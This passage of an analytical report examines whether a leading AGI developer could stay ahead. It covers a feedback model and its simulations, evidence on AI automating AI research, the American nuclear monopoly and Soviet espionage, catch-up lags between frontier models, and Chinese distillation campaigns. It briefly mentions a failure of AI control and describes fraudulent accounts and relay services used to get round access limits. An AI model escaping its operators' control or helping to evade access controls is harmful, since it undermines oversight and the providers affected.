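The same test gives different results for two of Sytsma's other cases, the "scaling wall" and the "development flywheel". The follower catches up quickly in both, but the feedbacks are weak in the scaling wall, while in the development flywheel AI improves rapidly with use and spreads rapidly as it improves.

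| Case | Ample hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) | Lead in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | Fades |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 | Fades very slowly |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | Grows |

Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap, which gives the follower more time to respond, but it does not change either condition and so cannot make a growing lead fade.

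### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. The leader began each run with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it got an outside boost to its technology, deployment and hardware. This head start is different from a lead in time over the next developer. The largest boost, kept up for 24 months, would make the leader about seven times as strong in each area.

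Sytsma counts how many runs reach a 100-fold gap in income within 20 years. Starting from equal incomes, the leader's income would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year to reach that gap. If the leader then put a tenth of its income into hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's annual income on hardware each year.

| Head start | Lead fades, fast investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | Lead fades, slow investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
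|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

The lead fades in about a fifth of the runs, no matter how long the head start lasts. A longer head start widens the initial gap, but the feedbacks determine whether the gap then grows or shrinks. When it grows, a larger initial gap reaches 100-fold sooner, so more runs reach that level within 20 years.

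Self-reinforcing technology was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, or 96%. Of the other 82, 80 reached it through hardware investment and only two through the deployment loop alone. Leaders that relied on the deployment loop usually ran short of hardware as they expanded. Sytsma reports that the median time to reach the gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with the technology took only three years.

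### Why the shares are not probabilities

These results depend heavily on the parameter ranges. Sytsma draws λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are positive before the model runs. The simulations therefore cannot show how likely self-reinforcing technology is.

A reader with a different view of λx can reweight the results. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have a positive λx, and 78% of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Someone who gave a positive λx (self-reinforcing technology) a 20% chance and accepted every other assumption would expect a 100-fold gap in about 20% of cases, rather than the 51% in the simulations.

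The ranges also favour the deployment loop. β and ρ each average 0.5, so their product averages 0.25, while λxλz is at most 0.108 when λx is negative. Sytsma says neither β nor ρ has any empirical precedent, and he chose the wide ranges to avoid ruling out important cases. He also draws each number independently, although in reality some might rise or fall together.

Rivals may catch up faster than the model allows. At the lowest value of λx, the technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve by itself. If rivals could halve it in six months, λx would be about −1.4, far below the model's range.

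A growing lead can also stay small. With a three-month head start and fast investment, the lead grows in about 80% of runs, but in 33.8% of all runs it grows and stays below the 100-fold mark. Across the simulations, the leader in such runs is on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years. Many pairs of countries today differ by more than that without one dominating the other.

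### Whether the follower can stop a growing lead

Sytsma reran the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap, this time letting the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and expansion by restricting its access to chips and infrastructure. In "ecosystem containment", the follower limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries through measures such as technical standards and purchasing rules. The table shows how often each response kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

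| Response | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial worked well against leads that grew through hardware because it weakened several parts of the loop at once. It did little against self-reinforcing technology, partly because the response Sytsma tested was small. Even strong denial lowered λx by only 0.06, while the positive values drawn for it averaged 0.25, so technology usually remained self-reinforcing. These results don't cover a response that stopped the leader from automating its research.

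Acting earlier helped, especially against self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial succeeded in about 25% of runs if it began early enough. Sytsma concludes that an early, weak response works better than a late, strong one. This conclusion is too strong for leads without self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial begun at a fivefold gap did much better than weak denial and almost as well as strong denial begun earlier. The results for those leads also come from only about 80 runs.

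The tests assume that the follower can carry out these policies. A country with a fifth of the leader's income might be unable to cut off the leader's access to chips unless it controlled an essential part of the supply chain or had powerful allies.

### What the model leaves out

The equations are linear with fixed coefficients, so a lead must either shrink towards zero or grow without limit. In reality, a follower might copy faster as the gap widened, because there would be more to copy. Sytsma notes that the gap would then become very large but remain finite. The 100-fold results are therefore less reliable than the distinction between forces that widen a lead and forces that narrow it.

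Developers can turn deployment into income more easily under the assumption that AI can replace people in every job. If some work still needed people, each additional AI worker would add less to output. Sytsma analyzes this case and finds that a lead could still grow without limit, though the timing of that growth would probably change.

The model also leaves out third countries, alliances, trade in goods between the two economies and sudden breakthroughs. It treats chips, data centres and electricity as a single quantity. It assumes that AI systems always do what their operators intend, but in reality a serious failure of control could destroy the leader's advantage or harm both sides. The model measures only income, which is its most important limitation for the claim about power.

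### Whether AI research already speeds itself up

Since most of the extreme results involve a positive λx, the evidence on automated AI research matters more than any other input. Sytsma bases his highest value on Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. He starts with recent software progress, which has been equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months, or a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He then supposes that automation makes this progress four times as fast for the leader alone, that half of it improves technology in general, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives imitation:

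0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.50. The calculation is flawed because it gives the leader a constant gain each year, whereas λx grows in proportion to the existing gap. If the leader gained 0.53 a year, the follower closed the gap at a rate of 0.15, and nothing else affected it, the gap would level off at about 3.5, which is still an enormous 34-fold lead in technology.

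Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study the feedback more directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI could reach self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. This is closely related to λx. If two developers had the same inputs and shared no ideas, the leader's proportional lead would grow only if progress became faster at higher levels of technology. Copying would lower λx further.

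Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

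They estimate that the actual figure is about 9% a point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when the evidence that AI helped engineers at all was inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

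The 9% may well be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' work is only one part of research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point over the same range.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. By one estimate cited in the paper, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the paper's estimate of the actual effect. But research effort may also be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

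### Signs that the feedback is getting stronger

AI's contribution to research has clearly grown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people used chatbots mainly for short pieces of code between 2023 and 2025, and that coding agents can now write entire files. According to company figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, because engineers may now write code they would once have considered not worth the effort. Comparing research decisions is more informative. Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

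AI agents may be making the easiest improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. Progress could be quick while the low branches still have fruit, then slow sharply if the robot cannot reach higher.

A METR experiment offers some support for this. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already made 82 improvements that together made training 33 times as fast. The AI models started from a highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000, and made only small further gains. But by then people also found the task difficult, needing about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. The experiment tested only one narrow kind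 of research.

Computing power could also limit the feedback. Some better algorithms help only when a developer also trains larger models, so research could produce methods that the available chips can't fully exploit. But better AI could also earn more money to buy more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold leaves out. This resembles Sytsma's hardware route and could help a lead grow even if AI research alone fell short of the threshold.

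### What full automation could change

AGI could presumably do nearly all AI research, so the current figures may be a poor guide to what happens once it exists. Eth and Davidson consider the stage when AI systems have replaced human researchers and hardware stays fixed. Better software would then directly increase how much research the systems could do. Progress would accelerate if the return to research were above 1, meaning that software improved faster than the required research effort grew.

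Eth and Davidson conclude that the return is probably above 1. They think the first fully automated systems could create dramatically more advanced ones within months. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is 1, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown, so small errors in measuring past progress could change the answer.

Eth and Davidson recognise that a fixed supply of chips limits the number of experiments and that training each new system takes time. They reply that better algorithms have made both experiments and training more efficient, and could do so again. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden extend the analysis by modelling the initial speed-up from automation and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Both papers rely heavily on the same earlier estimates, so the second does not independently confirm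 that the return is above 1.

Even if AI research accelerated itself, the gains might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, while progress in messier work remained slow. The leader could then pull far ahead in research software without gaining a similar lead in the economy. Sytsma's λx could stay negative during such an acceleration because it describes technology that makes the whole economy more productive.

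## What the American nuclear monopoly shows

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For the four years and six weeks in between, only the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city. Both sides of the argument over whether the first AGI would concentrate power use this period as evidence. Those who doubt that it would point out that the United States did not come to dominate the world, and those who think it would reply that the United States could have done so but chose not to.

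### A small arsenal that nobody had assembled

The American nuclear stockpile stayed tiny for most of the monopoly, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993).

| Year | Weapons | Combined force (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

President Harry Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in April 1947 how few atomic bombs the United States had. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes the meeting. The commission's report left the number blank, and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman the figure aloud. None of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams that had assembled bombs had broken up, and the military crews replacing them had not finished training.

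Production was slow partly because the bomb needed rare materials. The main source of uranium ore was a single mine in the Belgian Congo, and miners expected to exhaust most of its accessible ore that year. The plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, were in precarious condition. But the United States had also let its lead shrink. Most of the well-known scientists left the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1945, and Hewlett and Duncan describe the remaining laboratory as a shell of the wartime organisation.

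Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the atomic bomb, and they did not always hit their target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* (2012), the crew in a July 1946 test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific missed the target ship by nearly half a mile, despite months of practice and perfect weather, and the ship stayed afloat. In a war, crews would also have had to reach Soviet cities from bases abroad.

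### Why the monopoly did not become dominance

American planners did not think the bomb alone would win a war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that their first plan, Pincher, relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India for a rapid atomic air offensive while the United States mobilised to invade the Soviet Union. Studies at the time concluded that the Soviet army could easily overrun much of Western Europe. By 1948, the planners expected American and British troops to fight a retreat and then try to hold the Rhine.

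The Harmon Report, written by a military committee in 1949, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry. It also concluded that the attacks would not appreciably weaken the public's will to fight, and might even strengthen it. The damage would have been terrible, but a government that had survived the German invasion might well have fought on.

Some officers wanted to strike first, before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs. In December 1947, the board that evaluated the Bikini tests urged the government to prepare for offensive action against any state preparing to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that Truman should consider the change. Gentile explains that preventive war never became official policy, partly because Americans believed their country should not strike first and partly because nobody could say what would justify an attack.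 Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman's memoirs apply later ideas about deterrence to a period when planners mainly thought about winning. But the decision against preventive war is clear, and in 1950 the Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson from his post for publicly recommending one.

It is hard to tell how much weakness, rather than restraint, kept the United States from using its nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. In 1947, it could not have done so even if Truman had wanted to, because it had only about a dozen unassembled bombs. By 1949, it had 170, and restraint probably mattered more.

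The monopoly brought some benefits. *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy* argues, in its chapter *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly*, that the bomb let the United States manage threats without a military effort like that of World War II. The country could bring its troops home and still feel safe. It gained security and saved money, but that is much less than control over the Soviet Union.

### How the United States kept the secret

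The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, set the pattern for later secret programmes. It told people only what they needed for their own task, a practice called compartmentalisation, and hid its spending from most of Congress. Its laboratory at Los Alamos stood on a remote mesa in New Mexico, where security officers listened to telephone calls and read the mail. Elsewhere, one agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years to watch suspects.

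Officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 suspected cases of espionage during the wartime atomic bomb project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In one case, several clergymen in the South preached sermons about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. The project's own historians thought secrecy depended largely on patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, which did not restrain people who lacked that loyalty.

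Congress made secrecy permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian commission in charge of the weapons. The Act also stopped the United States from sharing weapons information with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. After losing access, Britain developed its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

The secrecy also hurt the United States. The airmen who would drop the bombs knew almost nothing about how they worked, and the Commission gave its scientific advisers the stockpile figures only by word of mouth. In a 1949 speech described in FAS's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the Act, said that only a few people knew whether the country had five bombs or 500. He thought the question of disclosure was fundamental to democratic government.

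### How Soviet spies got through

The Manhattan Project stayed secret from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, which had many sympathisers in Britain and the United States. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) dates the first Soviet reports of a possible bomb to September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up the project. These reports came from British officials secretly working for Moscow. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov found another clue in the secrecy itself. He noticed that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him.

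The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who worked in the theoretical division at Los Alamos. He gave Soviet intelligence detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, supplied information on implosion, the method of setting off the bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed on more. The Los Alamos National Laboratory counts a fourth spy there, the technician Oscar Seborer, whose role became public only in 2019.

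Compartmentalisation could not stop Fuchs, because his work gave him access to some of the most important secrets. He, Hall and Greenglass did not know about one another's spying, so catching one would not necessarily have exposed the others. Soviet scientists could also check Fuchs's information against Hall's.

Counterintelligence officers stopped several espionage attempts at Berkeley and Chicago, but the historian Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that they caught no spy at Los Alamos. They did not realise how badly they had failed. Aftergood (2014) quotes the project's internal history of 1944 in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. The history's writers believed the project had prevented any substantial loss of information. Fuchs confessed only in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. A developer that has found no theft may therefore already have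 suffered one.

The Department of Energy thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept Soviet spies out. Most of the spies volunteered out of conviction, so checks for people who needed money would have missed them. This judgement applies to one unusual period, when many educated people in the West sympathised with the Soviet Union.

### How much time the spies saved

The first Soviet device was almost identical to the one that the United States had tested in 1945. Even so, most estimates of the time saved are modest:

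- The Department of Energy estimates at least 12 to 18 months.
- Flerov, in an interview recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), put it at one or two years at most.
- History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone.

Flerov had an interest in crediting Soviet scientists, and some former intelligence officers had an interest in crediting the spies. The historian John Earl Haynes, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, makes the stronger claim that espionage let the Soviet Union build the bomb with a fraction of the American cost, labour and time. The claim about time does not fit the dates well, since the Soviet crash programme took four years from August 1945, while the Manhattan Project took about three from its creation in 1942.

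Wellerstein doubts that anyone can put a reliable figure on the saving, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated all the work themselves. Most of the work of building a bomb is making the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. The spies sent some information about how to make it, but Soviet engineers still had to work out most of the processes and build the plants.

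If the spies saved the Soviet Union between six months and two years, the American monopoly would otherwise have lasted between about four and a half and six years. The lost time came when the monopoly was becoming much more valuable, because the American arsenal was growing from 170 weapons in 1949 to 299 in 1950 and 438 in 1951. The spies may have prevented the only period in which the United States would have had both a monopoly and a large arsenal.

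Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had expected the country's nuclear lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They concluded that lasting security would require an international agreement.

### The offer to give up the monopoly

The United States tried to negotiate international control of nuclear weapons in 1946. A group of advisers led by Lilienthal proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own or control the materials and plants needed for nuclear weapons everywhere, so that no country would have its own supply. On 14 June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. He added that violators would be sure to be punished, and that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

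The two sides disagreed about whether disarmament or enforcement should come first. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted every country to ban the weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto, which protected the Soviet Union in a body where most members sided with the United States. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* concludes that neither side showed any willingness to compromise. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted on 31 December, ten members supported Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

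Soviet archives suggest that better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945, and he wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that he made an apparent concession in November 1946, when he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

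The monopoly therefore gave the United States little bargaining power over what it most wanted, a Soviet agreement not to build a bomb. The Soviet Union expected to succeed in building one, and accepting the plan would have meant opening its territory to inspectors and stopping its weapons work while it was behind. A state close to matching a rival's AGI might refuse a similar offer for the same reasons.

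### How far the comparison with AI goes

Theft could matter far more for AI than it did for the bomb. Even with the design Fuchs stole, the Soviet Union still had to build a plutonium industry, whereas many states already have data centres that could run stolen weights. A similar security failure could therefore end a monopoly on AGI within weeks, although a thief with few chips would gain much less.

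An AGI could also widen its holder's lead during the monopoly by automating AI research. Nuclear weapons did not help anyone design or build more of them, and American research slowed after 1945. The holder of an AGI could put it to use sooner, on data centres it already has. The slow start of the American arsenal is therefore weak evidence that an AGI lead would grow slowly at first.

Political restraint may not carry over to AGI either. Using the monopoly against the Soviet Union would have meant killing large numbers of civilians. The holder of an AGI could gain wealth, influence or access to other countries' networks without killing anyone, so it might use its advantage more readily. A rival might also fail to notice until it was too late to respond.

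Ownership was also different. In 1946, the Senate voted unanimously to make atomic energy a government monopoly. AI companies depend on customers, which the bomb did not have. A national AGI project would look more like the Manhattan Project, but it would have to recruit from an industry whose staff and methods already move between companies.

It may be fairer to judge secrecy by how much it hinders rivals than by whether it is complete. Wellerstein notes that after the war many scientists thought secrecy was pointless, because Hiroshima had shown that a bomb could work and other physicists could discover the rest. In his account, the better-informed generals, such as Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted only to delay others and make the bomb more expensive for them. By that standard, American secrecy may have achieved something even though it failed to keep out spies. An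 AI developer could likewise gain useful time even if it could not protect its methods completely.

The American nuclear monopoly is only one case, but it disproves the claim that being the only state with a revolutionary weapon always brings dominance. It cannot show how likely AGI would be to bring dominance, because the United States was poorly prepared and reluctant to attack. A fairer test would need a state with a nuclear monopoly, a large arsenal and the will to use it, and no state has had all three.

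## How quickly rivals have caught up with leading AI models

OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed ahead of every other AI model for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4, and June 2026. The median model kept first place for about seven weeks, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

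### First place by model and by company

Epoch AI counts models rather than companies, so the seven-week figure exaggerates how often one company overtakes another. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3-pro took first place from OpenAI's own o3. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI seems to have led from September 2024 to November 2025, except for 16 days in spring 2025 when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead. OpenAI took the lead with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and lost it to Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

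OpenAI's lead was sometimes small during those 14 months. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had scored 147 a month earlier. At the index's usual pace of 14 points a year, three points equal less than three months of progress. A company can therefore hold first place for over a year while a rival is close behind.

### How far behind the open models are

A developer that did no research of its own would be as far behind as the best open model, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that between 1 January and 28 May 2026 the best open model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months. For each day in that period, its researchers took the highest-scoring open model available, found the last day on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better, and counted the days between the two dates.

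The result depends on what "clearly better" means. Index scores are estimates, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open model as having caught up if the model beats the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model that is probably still worse can qualify. If the open model's score must be higher than the leader's, the average lag rises to six months.

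The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had reached 150 on 7 August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro raised the top score to about 153 on 18 November. Epoch AI's method, applied to the plain scores, would count from the day before Gemini 3 Pro's release and give a lag of five months. Counting from GPT-5's release gives eight and a half months, the time OpenAI had that level of ability before Kimi K2.6 matched it. The longer figure would matter more to a developer that wanted to use its lead.

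The gap in capability also suggests a longer lag. The best open model was 8 points behind on average (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), or about seven months of progress at the usual pace. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Open models do not seem to be closing the gap.

Comparisons between countries give similar figures. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two Chinese open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The four-month lead in the earlier example of two developers is therefore realistic for an American company over its Chinese rivals, but it is probably too long for one leading American company over another.

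### What the scores leave out

Epoch AI can score only models with enough public test results, so its index misses stronger, unreleased models. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. Both problems make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer distinguishes them. The index deals with this by combining old and new tests into one scale. Comparisons across several years therefore depend on how well the tests are linked, and those among the top models depend on the few tests that are still hard.

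A single score can hide large differences between skills. Moonshot AI admits that its newer model, Kimi K3, trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company also claims Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If the claim is right, a follower could be months behind overall and still lead in a skill with military or commercial value.

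### Discovery, publication, staff and open releases

Most changes in the lead probably came from independent discovery. Anthropic and Google, which both took first place from OpenAI, have large research staffs. They could also learn from a competitor's success without seeing its methods. After OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reasoning models worked, others knew the idea was worth pursuing, much as physicists learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, early in 2025, and Google passed OpenAI at the end of March.

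Published research also helps followers, and leaders can learn from it. DeepSeek described how it trained its V3 model in a public technical report. China's commerce ministry says that American companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*.

Employees can legally take know-how to a competitor when they change jobs, or they can steal it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The charge shows that employees can pass secrets to rivals this way, but it doesn't show how much time, if any, the two companies saved.

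When a developer openly releases a model's weights, any rival, however far behind, can immediately download the model and build on it without repeating the research or training. Governments could prevent this by banning open releases, but many companies oppose a ban. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, though Anthropic did not sign.

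### How distillation works

A distiller trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, after throwing away bad ones such as code that fails its tests. The distiller can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts, then use those grades as rewards in further training.

The most useful answers for distillation include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its final answer. A student model learns little about solving the next mathematics problem from a bare answer, because only the full working shows each step. Developers therefore have good reason to hide this reasoning from customers. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's handling of chains of thought that could have made distillation cheaper.

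Anthropic has published the clearest figures on the scale of distillation. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could also reach. OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts on Gemini.

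Sixteen million exchanges are not much training data. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, they would total 16 billion tokens, while developers use trillions of words in the first stage of training. The distiller would still need to do that first stage itself. The copied answers are more useful later, when the model learns to reason, write software and carry out long tasks.

### The American accusation of September 2026

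On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), puts the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The table gives the agencies' account, except that the details for Z.AI come from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

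| Company | Period | American models | What the company wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning, writing, legal work and agent tasks for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o for Kimi K2, Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and others | Software engineering and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Versions of Claude, and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation |
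| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Versions of Claude and Gemini | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Versions of Claude and GPT-5 | Coding and agent tasks for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

American AI companies do not sell to customers in China, so the distillers had to disguise themselves. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass requests on and hide where they came from. The Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Their software switched routes automatically if one stopped working, and they checked the quality of the answers in case the American company had started tampering with them.

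The agencies want American companies to do that. Help Net Security lists the signs they should look for, such as accounts that run nonstop, new subscriptions that hit their limit immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. A company can then secretly switch a suspected distiller to a weaker model, or show it less of the reasoning. Honest customers whose accounts look suspicious would also get worse answers, so a company that sells access has to accept some distillation or lose some business.

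### China's reply and the strength of the evidence

China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless the next day. It described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. It accused the United States of trying to suppress competition and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China 'Willing' To Hold AI Talks With US Despite Row Over Models* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

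The ministry mostly defended distillation as a practice, and its general denial did not address the agencies' claims about particular models. Chinese state media objected that the agencies had provided no evidence (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This objection has some merit, because the agencies mainly list models, dates and purposes for each company, without account records that an outsider could check.

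Some of the details also look wrong. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two of the models they list, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. The original R1 was already public by then, so neither model could have helped train it, though they might have contributed to later versions. The agencies' list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

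The main accusation is still plausible despite these problems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already seen and reported similar activity on their own systems, although all three would benefit from action against Chinese competitors. The agencies' claim that distillation forms the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy is much less certain. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies valued the copied data but don't establish how much worse their models would have been without it.

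The agencies argue more convincingly that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 leaves out the cost of any data the company obtained through distillation. A follower that learns from a leader's model benefits from research the leader paid for, so its own spending is a poor guide to what it would cost to reach the same level alone.

### What copying does not supply

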